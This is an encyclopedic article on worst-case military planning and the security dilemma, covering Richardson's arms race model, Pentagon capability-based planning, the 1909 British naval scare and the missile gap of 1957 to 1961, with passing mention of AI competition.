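# Worst-case military planning and the arms race in artificial intelligence

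## Worst-case planning, the security dilemma and arms races

Worst-case planning means sizing military forces against the most dangerous plausible rival rather than the most likely one. It is a common explanation of arms races, in which two or more rivals build up arms quickly, each largely in response to the other. A state buys weapons against the worst a rival might be able to do. The rival sees the purchase, cannot be sure it is defensive, and plans against its own worst case. Both can end up with more arms than either wanted and be no safer than before. Since the late 2010s, officials and scholars have applied this reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), especially in the United States and China, though they dispute whether the two countries' competition in AI is an arms race.

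### Why planners look past the likely threat

A weapon's lead time, the years between the decision to buy it and its entry into service, often exceeds a decade for a modern combat aircraft. A ministry that considers only who is likely to attack next year will therefore buy too late for the war it eventually has to fight. Conetta and Knight (1998), in *Dueling with Uncertainty*, noted that the US Department of Defense used simulated wars set in 2014 to guide its 1997 defence review. Nobody in 1997 could say who the enemy would be in 2014, so the planners left the enemy unnamed and worked from what it might be able to do.

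Secrecy makes this worse, because governments hide their best weapons, and their intentions are even harder to know than their arsenals. Intentions also change. The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to the same view. New technology adds to the uncertainty. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, recalled that in the 1930s every major power knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but nobody knew how armies would use them until Germany overran Poland and France. He argued that strategists do not know how a rival will use AI or how powerful it will become, and that the mere possibility of a surprise is enough to increase their fears.

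Preparing for a threat that never appears is also far less harmful than failing to prepare for one that does. Suppose an air-defence system costs 1 unit and works perfectly, and that an attack without it would cause a loss of 20 units. A planner who buys the system loses 1 whether or not the threat appears. A planner who does not buy it loses 20 if the threat appears and nothing otherwise, so if the threat has probability p, the average loss is 20p. Buying gives the lower average loss whenever 20p is more than 1, which means whenever the threat is likelier than 5%, already a low threshold.

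A worst-case planner ignores the likelihood p. He compares the worst result of buying, a loss of 1, with the worst result of not buying, a loss of 20, so he buys however small p is. When p is 0.1%, the expected loss from not buying is 0.02, and he accepts a loss fifty times as large to avoid it. A purchase against a threat that may never appear is a hedge. In practice planners do limit what they hedge against (Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, spoke of the "worst plausible case"), but plausibility is a matter of judgement, and secrecy makes more threats seem plausible.

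Both calculations leave out the rival's response. They treat the threat like a flood, which is equally likely whatever the planner builds. If the purchase leads the rival to develop a countermeasure, the planner has to buy again, and five rounds of this raise the price of protection from 1 to 5 and the threshold from 5% to 25%. The purchase may also raise p by convincing a rival who had no plan to attack that he should prepare for war.

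Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 that has the same omission. It was about a proposed railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, either Britain or Russia would gain an advantage by building alone, defensive for Britain and offensive for Russia. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better or worse off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis noticed that it never mentioned the case in which neither country built.

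He thought that this fear of being caught without arms while the other side has them was the strongest driver of the problem. Much therefore depends on how large the 20 in the example really is. If the loss from being caught out is 3 instead of 20, the threat has to be likelier than one in three for buying arms to be worthwhile. When American officials argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. One could hold either view with the same estimate of Soviet progress.

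### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so that they respond. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, as the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* notes. Herz began from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Groups in that position gather power to escape the power of others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. The cycle then repeats, even though nobody meant harm.

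The British historian Herbert Butterfield developed almost the same idea as Herz in the same years and called it "Hobbesian fear", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. According to *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion, while Herz believed that adversaries could come to see each other's fear.

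Most people now know the security dilemma in the form Jervis gave it. He pointed out that in domestic life a person can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming other states. A navy large enough to keep a trading nation's sea lanes open is also large enough to raid another country's coast and cut off its colonies. Between the wars, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have been sincere, but the British fleet was the same size whether he was or not.

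Leaders see this more easily in others than in themselves. At a Senate hearing on the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet guilt. Jervis argued that leaders who believe this think the only drawback of buying arms is the expense, and that when in doubt they can "play it safe" by buying more.

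Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. He suggested asking how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If the answer is less than a dollar, each reply is smaller than the build-up that provoked it, and the exchange dies down. Where attack has the advantage, states also expect short wars, so they cannot safely wait for clear evidence that a rival is arming. Leaders' beliefs about which side has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before 1914 most leaders thought that attack had the advantage, and trenches and machine guns proved them wrong only after the war had begun.

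The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Forts are clearly defensive. So was Russia's choice of a wider railway gauge than its neighbours, which would have slowed Russian trains heading out as much as an invader's supply trains coming in. Most weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks of the interwar years, remarked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which can only be used once the other side's planes come, covered the Egyptian attack on Israel in 1973. Jervis accepted this but still thought that many weapons are distinctly offensive or defensive enough for a state to show its purposes by what it buys. He combined the two variables into four situations.

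| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and so are first strikes in a crisis. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma operates, but states can often be secure at the same time. Jervis placed most of history here. |
| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning. | Doubly stable. Europe could have been here before 1914 if its leaders had understood their own weapons. |

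Nuclear weapons ought to ease the security dilemma. A state with second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a surprise nuclear attack, does not need to match its rival's arsenal, and both sides can have that capability at once. Yet Jervis observed in 1978 that most of what the United States spent on deterring a direct attack went to redundant systems, as insurance against the worst contingencies anyone could conceive. Buying so much insurance makes a state's intentions hard to judge, because a very large force of land-based missiles could belong to a cautious state or to one that hoped to destroy the other side's missiles on the ground.

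He proposed the reverse of worst-case planning for anti-submarine weapons. He wrote that the United States might benefit from giving up its ability to counter an unlikely Soviet submarine campaign in a long conventional war, if that reassured Moscow that its missile submarines were safe.

Signals of this kind may be harder to send than he supposed. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that where defence has the advantage, all states have reason to buy defensive arms. Buying them therefore proves little, and a state must make large concessions before others believe its motives are good. He found that a state can prove it is harmless without running a risk only where observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

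### When arming provokes and when restraint invites attack

Two opposite theories of how wars begin bear on whether to arm. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which trace both theories to a book that Jervis published in 1976, leaders in both adopt a policy because they wrongly expect the other side to comply. In the spiral model, a state arms or threatens because it believes its rival will back down, but the rival is frightened and arms in turn. In the deterrence model, a state holds back or makes concessions because it believes this will satisfy its rival, but the rival concludes that it can take more.

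Under the spiral model, a state whose rival wants only to be safe should reassure it, arming only as far as defence requires and in forms that threaten nobody. Under the deterrence model, a state whose rival wants to expand should arm early and visibly, before the rival has made its calculations. Jervis thought neither model was right in general. France demanded a great deal of security between the wars, which may have caused needless hostility in the 1920s. Britain, anxious not to repeat 1914, treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and Jervis wrote that this policy "helped destroy Europe".

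So the choice depends on what the rival wants, which planners say they cannot know. Worst-case planners assume that every rival is aggressive, and they apply the deterrence model even when the evidence points the other way. This mistake is hard to discover afterwards, because a rival that arms in response out of fear looks just like an aggressive one.

A spiral can also occur when nobody is mistaken. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) treats the dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model. In its account, states that seek only security can still compete and damage their relations. Another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes spirals fed by misperception from "tragic" ones caused by security competition itself. The two kinds need different remedies. Better intelligence and more empathy can correct a misperception, but if both sides are right that they cannot see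 inside each other's arsenals, they need a way to do so.

Jervis thought it could help to use inspection and to break one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before risking much. He compared the states' position to a stag hunt, in which all the hunters eat well if everyone stays at his post, but each will chase a rabbit if he doubts the others. Writers on advanced AI call this kind of game a trust dilemma. Inspection helps states in this position, but it cannot show what a government will want in ten years.

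### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to put the causes of war into equations while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what became of them. The equations describe a process of action and reaction, the claim that one side's weapons programme, or even the prospect of one, triggers a programme on the other side. If x and y are the arms of two countries, then

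dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two countries add to their arms. The terms ky and lx are each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms ax and by are "fatigue", the drag that a country's existing arms place on further growth, and g and h are standing "grievances", which lead a country to arm even against an unarmed rival. The two countries' arms levels stabilize if fatigue outweighs reaction, so that ab is larger than kl, and otherwise climb without limit.

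To see what worst-case planning does here, let each country overestimate the other's arms by a share m. This is an addition to Richardson's model, and a simple one: k becomes k(1 + m). Take the symmetric case too, in which the two countries are alike. Richardson made much the same simplification when he tested his equations on the rival alliances before 1914, as lecture notes from Florida State University show. Each country's arms then follow

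dx/dt = k(1 + m)x − ax + g

and the level at which they stop growing is g/(a − k(1 + m)). With a = 0.5, k = 0.4 and g = 1, the results are as follows.

| Overestimate of the rival's arms (m) | Level at which each side settles |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| 10% | 16.7 |
| 20% | 50 |
| 24% | 250 |
| 25% or more | none: arms grow without limit |

If both countries overestimate each other's arms by 20%, each ends up with five times as many arms as if both had counted correctly, because each reacts to an inflated figure and the other then overestimates and reacts to the result. One government cannot prevent this buildup just by counting correctly itself. If only one country overestimates by 20%, it settles at about 16.9 and the other at about 15.5, compared with 10 each if both had counted correctly.

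After ten periods, an observer would have trouble telling which of the three pairs would stop arming. Starting from zero, the accurate pair has reached 6.3 by then, the pair with a 20% error has reached 9.1, and the pair with a 25% error has reached 10.

The numbers are illustrative. No measurements of k or a from a real rivalry justify them, and different values would move the breaking point. The model represents budgets only through the fatigue term, and it omits third countries, differences in weapon quality, negotiation and the decision to go to war. It also holds m fixed, although intelligence improves and governments sometimes underestimate their rivals. Most importantly, the countries in the model never look ahead. Richardson described his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

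There is little evidence for Richardson's equations of arms races. Richardson found that military spending before 1914 grew exponentially, as his model allows, and took this as support. Smith objects that the same curve can come from causes inside each country, such as an arms industry seeking orders, or from two countries both responding to a third. Most surveys find little sign of stable equations of this type in spending data. India and Pakistan were a partial exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

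Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who advised the US government, doubted this account. In a 1982 essay, reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), he suggested that "arms race" might be mainly a metaphor. He argued that Soviet forces developed according to the five-year cycle of the Soviet economic plan and the habits of the Soviet bureaucracy. The Soviet Union responded to the overall level of American defence effort, and in detail to the tactical threat from particular weapons, but seldom answered one programme with another. Gray used this argument against people who opposed new American missiles because they thought each one would provoke a Soviet response. But if rivals arm largely for reasons of their own, a state also cannot assume that its purchases deter them.

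### Planning without a named enemy

During the Cold War the Pentagon knew whom it was planning against. In 1991, as the Soviet threat receded, General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was running out of demons and was down to Castro and Kim Il Sung. Yet the budget the Pentagon proposed in 1997 was still about 77% of the 1991 level. Conetta and Knight, two critics of American defence policy, thought a change in planning method had helped keep it that high.

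Until then planners had mostly worked from threats, naming an enemy, estimating his forces and buying enough to beat them. From the late 1980s analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, promoted capability-based planning, which starts from what some adversary might be able to do and varies the assumptions about who he is, how strong he is and how fast he appears. James Winnefeld of RAND wanted to free planners from the "tyranny of scenario plausibility", and in a 1992 report for the Joint Staff he urged them to consider wars to which they could see no path from current events.

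Conetta and Knight charged that this made worst-case thinking routine, since any danger with a probability above zero could now count as a requirement. They also objected to how planners reasoned from large numbers of improbable wars. The 1997 review used "wild card" scenarios, each of them unlikely, and justified preparing for them by claiming that the odds were better than even that at least one would occur. Even if true, that claim does little to justify the preparations. Twenty independent dangers with a 3.5% chance each give odds of about 51% that at least one will happen. But each falls below the 5% threshold of the earlier example, so a state that buys separate protection against every one spends 20 to avoid an expected loss of 14.

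Another of their examples was the Pentagon's goal of being able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time. They put the cost of the second-war capability at perhaps $50 billion a year, or $3 trillion over sixty years, for an event that might happen once in that time. They granted that the spending would make sense if a delay in the second war meant catastrophe, but denied that this was true of any regional war of the 1990s. They also cited estimates of North Korea's tank force. A plain tally gave almost 4,000 tanks, while a 1995 Brookings Institution study that adjusted for quality put the force at the equivalent of about 1,500 American ones. The tally is more than two and a half times the adjusted figure, a far larger gap than any in the table above.

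If planners assume that any adversary can buy whatever technology the market offers, they will treat every American advance as a future threat that justifies the next advance. Conetta and Knight called this a "solitary arms race".

The planners had a reasonable case, which Conetta and Knight report in order to attack it. Paul Davis of RAND wrote that the United States did not know who or what would pose the most serious future threat, and he was surely right on that narrow point. One flexible force can also cover many dangers, so the calculation that assumes twenty separate protections does not hold. The planners also had a precedent in Nazi Germany, which rearmed so fast that countries waiting for a clear threat responded too late.

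Conetta and Knight answered that a new great rival would give years of warning, because combat vehicles and aircraft now take three to five times as long to develop as they did in the 1930s, and Germany's industrial strength was already plain by 1928. This reply is fair but incomplete, since slow development delays the American response as much as the rival's rise. Their argument holds only if the United States starts well ahead, as it did in 1998. They named Russia and China as the most likely future rivals, and quoted one specialist's estimate that China would become a major military power between 2020 and 2050. That forecast has held up rather well, and it came from watching a particular country, as threat-based planners do.

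Neither method made planners account for the rival's response. The 1997 review proposed displaying overwhelming American strength to discourage other countries from competing at all. *Strategic Assessment 1997*, a study from the Pentagon's own National Defense University, warned that this was a "two-edged sword", because other countries might decide that their interests were at risk and that force was their only choice.

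## The British naval scare of 1909

Britain and Germany competed in building battleships before the First World War. The sharpest alarm came in March 1909, when British ministers told Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern battleships by April 1912. Germany had nine or ten by that date. Britain had meanwhile ordered eight such ships in a single year, twice as many as the thriftier half of the cabinet had wanted. The two sides argued much of this in public, so it is unusually easy to trace how a possible threat led Britain to build more ships.

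### The dreadnought

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the Royal Navy in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Its steam turbines also made it faster than any other battleship. Britain soon added battlecruisers of the *Invincible* class, which had similar guns, thinner armour and more speed. Politicians usually counted both types as dreadnoughts.

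Britain had the most to lose from the dreadnought, because it owned the largest fleet of older battleships. In a speech on 16 March 1909, Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, compared those older ships to a manufacturer's ageing machinery (Hansard, 1909). He said they would be useful for years yet but would all end on the scrap heap, and British superiority would then depend on dreadnoughts alone. A letter to The Spectator in 1908 had already called the new building policy "supreme folly" for setting off a burst of competitive shipbuilding. The policy's defenders could reply that other navies were about to build such ships anyway.

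McKenna estimated that a dreadnought took two years to build if the makers of guns and armour had advance notice. The heavy guns and their mountings, not the hull, took longest to make. The naval historian Matthew Seligmann explained in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010) that Britain had long built warships faster than anyone else. It could wait for a rival to start, order more ships than the rival had, and still finish first. If Germany could build as fast, Britain would have to order ships before it knew whether it needed them.

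### Early contracts and a new gun works

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, fixed the size of the fleet by law. The laws of 1900, 1906 and 1908 together provided for 38 battleships and 20 armoured cruisers by 1920, according to an answer in Hansard (1910). Under the 1908 law, Germany was to start building four large ships a year for four years.

Germany had published its building timetable, which should have made forecasting easy. It was building five dreadnoughts in early 1908, and each year's programme added four, so the total would rise to 9, 13, 17 and then 21. A forecast for any date depended only on how many of these yearly batches the yards would have finished by then.

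From 1906, British naval attachés in Berlin reported that German shipyards were building faster. Commander Philip Dumas judged that six yards could each finish a large battleship in two years if they prioritised speed. In August 1907 he saw that Krupp, the Essen firm that made most of the German navy's heavy guns, was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, concluded that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year, compared with the Admiralty's figure of six for Britain.

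On 13 October 1908, a Berlin newspaper reported that shipyards already had orders, not due until April 1909, for two battleships. Dumas's successor, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and added that builders were collecting materials. In February 1909 the Admiralty sought corroboration from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was now a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers. The Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship's keel. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909. All the main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

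Most of this was accurate, but the Admiralty assumed a good deal more. Only two of the four ships in the German 1909 programme had been ordered early, but the Admiralty assumed that the other two had been as well. It also assumed that ships begun early would be finished early, and it allowed for Germany doing the same the following year. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, defended these assumptions on 29 March in the debate printed in Hansard as *Vote of censure*. He said that where information was doubtful, the Admiralty had given national safety "the benefit of the doubt". Arthur Lee, speaking for the opposition, argued that Germany's intentions might change within a week, so only its capabilities counted.

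But Germany needed the new plant even if it meant to build exactly what its law prescribed. In a separate answer the same day, McKenna acknowledged that the 1908 law had made a large expansion necessary (Hansard, 1909). The workshops at Essen therefore gave little indication of whether Germany would go beyond its timetable. In 1912 an MP asked Winston Churchill, who had succeeded McKenna, whether Germany really built dreadnoughts almost as fast as Britain. Churchill replied that McKenna had meant the potential rate and not the actual one, which he called "a very important distinction" (Hansard, 1912).

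### The forecasts and the result

Several forecasts for different dates circulated in 1909, and people have often conflated them. The highest came from Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, whose speech The Spectator (1909) summarised. The magazine declined to discuss the government's own figures because it found them too confused and tentative.

| Who gave the figure | German dreadnoughts | By when | Where it appears |
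|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty, early 1908 | 9 | February 1911 | Hansard |
| McKenna, March 1909 | 13 | 1911 | Hansard |
| McKenna, if Germany also hurried the next four | 17 | April 1912 | Hansard |
| A member of the Admiralty board, privately | 17, possibly 21 | April 1912 | Seligmann |
| Balfour | 21, possibly 25 | July 1912 | The Spectator |
| German government | 13 | end of 1912 | Hansard |

McKenna presented 17 German ships as a possibility Britain should guard against, not as a prediction. Hansard (1910) records that a year later he counted only 13 built or under construction, and would not repeat the higher figure when an MP pressed him.

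Historians usually say Germany had completed nine dreadnoughts, which is correct for the end of March 1912. Seligmann gives ten for the spring, probably because that figure includes the *Oldenburg*, one of the two ships ordered early, which joined the fleet on 1 May. The thirteenth German dreadnought entered service in October 1912 and the seventeenth in August 1913. Germany did not reach 21 until after war had broken out. The German government's forecast was the most accurate in the table.

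The main error was underestimating how long German yards took to build a large ship. They needed 36 to 40 months, while McKenna's figures allowed for about 30 at most. Seligmann traces the delay to the German navy's habit of changing designs during construction, to late inspections, and to armour plate that seldom arrived on schedule because a single combine made nearly all of it. British visitors had seen excellent slips and workshops but could not see the paperwork, and little in the surviving British files suggests that anyone in London knew about the armour delays.

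### Four ships, six or eight

The Liberal government had promised to economise, and the chancellor, David Lloyd George, and Churchill, then at the Board of Trade, wanted to fund only four dreadnoughts in 1909. McKenna and his admirals asked for six and later eight. In January the admirals on the Admiralty board signed a statement affirming that Germany had accelerated its shipbuilding, and let it be known that they would resign if ministers ignored it. Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". The cabinet settled on four ships, with power to order parts for four more if the news from Germany grew worse.

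This satisfied neither the opposition nor much of the press. "We want eight and we won't wait" became the campaign slogan, and on 29 March the opposition moved a vote of censure to force the government to order all eight at once. Grey replied that an immediate order would not deliver the last ships any sooner than an order in July, and would commit the navy to a design that newer German ships might surpass. He argued that the urgent need was more capacity to make gun mountings, which the Admiralty was already arranging. This was a cheaper hedge than the opposition's, since a country that can build quickly can wait for better information before ordering more ships.

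The government won the vote, but in July McKenna announced the other four ships, also citing new dreadnoughts planned in Austria and Italy. The final order was for six battleships and two battlecruisers, according to *Dreadnought* (Ross, 2004). Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had demanded six, the economists had offered four, and they had compromised on eight. The navy's budget rose by about a quarter in two years, from about £32.3 million in 1908–9 to the £40.6 million that McKenna requested for 1910–11 (Hansard, 1910).

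Cesario (2016) uses the term "directed navalism" for the cooperation of senior officers, naval correspondents and politicians in support of a strong navy between 1884 and 1914. Arms makers also had an obvious interest in a strong navy. H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, had been warning the Admiralty about Krupp's expansion since 1906, and he published his story in *The Times* in August 1909. Officials distrusted him, and one noted in 1906 that they should seek confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". They had fewer doubts about Dawson, although his firm, Vickers, also stood to profit from a larger programme.

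According to Lee, British armour makers had expanded at the government's request until they could produce 45,000 tons a year, but received orders for under 14,500 tons in 1907 and 1908 together, about a sixth of their capacity for those two years. The shortage of orders gave the industry a strong reason to spread alarm, but it did not invent the early contracts, which Heath had reported before Dawson went to Germany.

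### The German view and the Haldane mission

Tirpitz told the German parliament at the end of March 1909 that he had promised the two contracts early to get a better price. He said the yards would receive no money until parliament voted it, and that he expected delivery 36 months after April 1909. He added that if Schichau had started early, it was to avoid dismissing workmen.

German officials told Grey that their programme served their own needs, and that they would not build one ship more if Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts, or one fewer if it stopped. If so, the British order could neither provoke nor discourage them, and Germany did keep to four ships a year for three years. Their claim that the programme had nothing to do with Britain is harder to believe. Lee quoted the reasoning given in the German law, that the fleet need not equal that of the greatest sea power because that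 power could not usually concentrate all its ships against Germany.

Grey also reported that many Germans feared a British attack on their fleet, which he called "a most wild apprehension". The fear had some basis, since Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the navy, had suggested such an attack to King Edward VII, though nobody took it up. Grey admitted that every debate about German shipbuilding fed this fear. He saw the security dilemma and proposed, as a partial remedy, that the two admiralties exchange information about their shipbuilding through their attachés.

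An exchange of information might have settled how fast Germany was building the battleship at Danzig, but not what Germany would do later. Grey pointed out that Germany could stockpile gun turrets without breaking its word, then build faster if the political situation changed. A treaty limiting the number of ships was even harder to reach. Britain had a small army, and a stronger German fleet could threaten Britain's existence, so it would accept only a treaty that kept its navy superior. A German government that signed such a treaty would have to defend it to the German public.

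In February 1912 the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. He met the chancellor, the Kaiser and Tirpitz. Britain wanted a substantial cut in German naval building. Germany wanted support for acquiring colonies and a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a future European war. Britain refused to make that promise, which would have left France to face Germany without British help, and the talks failed. On 14 June Germany enlarged its naval programme, as Churchill later told the Commons (Hansard, 1914). By 1912 each government understood fairly well what the other wanted but would not grant it, so better intelligence would not have saved the mission.

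### Did the Admiralty believe its own figures?

Many historians have sided with Lloyd George. A. J. A. Morris wrote that the fears rested on assumption and suspicion, and Nicholas Lambert argued more generally that the Admiralty before 1914 used public alarm about Germany for political and budgetary gain. Seligmann tested this view against the intelligence files.

Seligmann makes a strong case that the Admiralty was sincere. The prime minister had chosen McKenna for McKenna's scepticism about naval spending, and McKenna risked his career by changing his mind. One of the admirals gave the same alarming figures in a private letter to a fellow officer, whom he had no reason to mislead. In January 1913, long after the budget fight was over, an internal handbook still dated the two contracts to autumn 1908. Fisher's sincerity is the hardest to judge because he changed his arguments to suit the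 occasion, and Seligmann's evidence for it is how hard Fisher fought for the ships. None of this rules out that the navy also welcomed the money.

Seligmann finds that the Admiralty "consistently applied the worst possible interpretation" to news from Germany, and thinks this was probably prudent. Tirpitz had done what he had always denied doing, so the Admiralty no longer trusted his word about completion dates. Fisher said that Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

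Yet the Admiralty had heard the innocent explanation from its own attaché, Dumas, before the scare began. He later wrote that he had told Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early almost wholly for business reasons, to avoid laying men off. His memory seems sound, because ten days after they met, Fisher wrote to McKenna about an extra German dreadnought and gave slack work in the dockyards as the reason. Tirpitz gave much the same account seven months later. The explanation made a secret bid to overtake Britain less likely, but a forecast that considered only what Germany could build could not take it into account. It did not prove that the ships would be late, and a cautious navy might still have ordered a few more of its own.

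## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, a lead in long-range missiles, which became known as the missile gap. Fear of the gap spread after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and it helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency in 1960. US intelligence expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 launchers for intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but they had four. The United States still built a very large missile force after it discovered the mistake.

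### Sputnik and Khrushchev's claims

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States and against which there was no known defence. The Soviets launched Sputnik weeks later. By December US intelligence officers thought that the Soviet missile programme might already be a crash effort, according to Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). They estimated that the Soviets could have 500 missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to a 1968 review by the CIA officer Howard Stoertz in the agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). American bombers stood at unprotected bases, and the estimators thought that a Soviet force of the size they expected would put those bases in great danger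 in 1961.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of intercontinental missiles, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. They had little means of checking, whereas in 1909 British attachés had at least been able to visit German shipyards. The United States could monitor missile tests and had photographed the test range, but its U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union.

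Sherman Kent chaired the board that drafted the national estimates. In a draft note of February 1961, he wrote that information on Soviet missile production and deployment was so fragmentary that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. The office gave them because the missile was the one threat to American security against which there was no defense.

### What the Soviets could build and what they meant to build

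Analysts can estimate a country's capability, meaning how many missiles it could build if its leaders wanted as many as possible, or its intention, meaning how many they have probably decided to build. Planning against capability is safer, but capability is only an upper limit, and a country seldom builds as many of any one weapon as it can.

After Sputnik, the Americans first based their estimates on what the Soviets could build. They moved towards estimating what the Soviets intended to build, partly because the Soviets were testing less than expected. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft counted 15 tests since the previous November, although it had predicted 20 to 30. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace. The intelligence agencies based their February 1960 estimate on this judgement, and Parkinson and Potter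 compare its forecasts with the numbers that analysts later established.

| Soviet launchers in the middle of | Actual number | Air Force estimate | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Even after the agencies had stopped assuming a crash programme, their forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. The new method still relied on what the Soviets could make, since the low end of the range assumed the output of one factory and the high end the output of two. Stoertz wrote that the estimators expected a large, steady build-up because the Soviets were capable of it and because the missiles would be so valuable to their strategy. The estimators were therefore inferring Soviet intentions from Soviet capabilities and from their own view of what the Soviets should want.

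The Americans did not know that Soviet leaders had probably decided, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of their first intercontinental missiles. The missile flew well, but it was enormous, needed a huge amount of support equipment, and could not stay fueled for long. The Soviets kept testing it while they worked on a smaller replacement. The Americans took these tests as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely.

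The change of method caused a political quarrel in January 1960. A year earlier the defense secretary, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap. He explained that intelligence officers were now looking at what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. This made it sound as if the estimate of the threat had fallen only because the method had changed. Senator Lyndon Johnson called in Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, and demanded to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat" had changed. Dulles answered that the new figures also reflected better evidence about the Soviet programme. Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a bigger search for the missiles.

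The armed services disagreed as well. The Air Force accepted that there was no crash programme but believed that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, so its forecasts rose faster than the others. In the August 1960 estimate, it predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, while the Army and Navy predicted 200 and Dulles chose 400. The estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes, which according to Parkinson and Potter served the services' short-term interests. Even the Army and Navy's forecast was more than twice the true number.

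In June 1961 Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, argued that the estimate should give both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. Readers could then have seen how much of the estimated threat was based on evidence and how much on precaution.

### How satellites and a spy settled the numbers

By April 1960 an interagency group had examined about 95 places where the Soviets might be deploying intercontinental missiles. It could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. CIA analysts had also asked American contractors how much work a missile force required. They estimated that 500 missiles on the predicted schedule would take up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. They found no sign of such an effort.

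The Air Force thought that the search had missed the evidence. Stoertz recalled that the estimators also held that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean a lack of deployment. That was a reasonable explanation for not finding a single missile site in a region nobody had photographed, but a much weaker one for not finding evidence of half a million workers.

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. Satellites replaced them sooner than the analysts had hoped. In August the secret Corona programme returned the first usable pictures of the Soviet Union from space, and in December a satellite photographed a missile site. Earlier, in October, a new Soviet missile had exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people. As American analysts pieced together what had happened, they realised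 that the Soviets were developing a replacement for their first missile.

In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. He said that Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge missile programme that hardly existed, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

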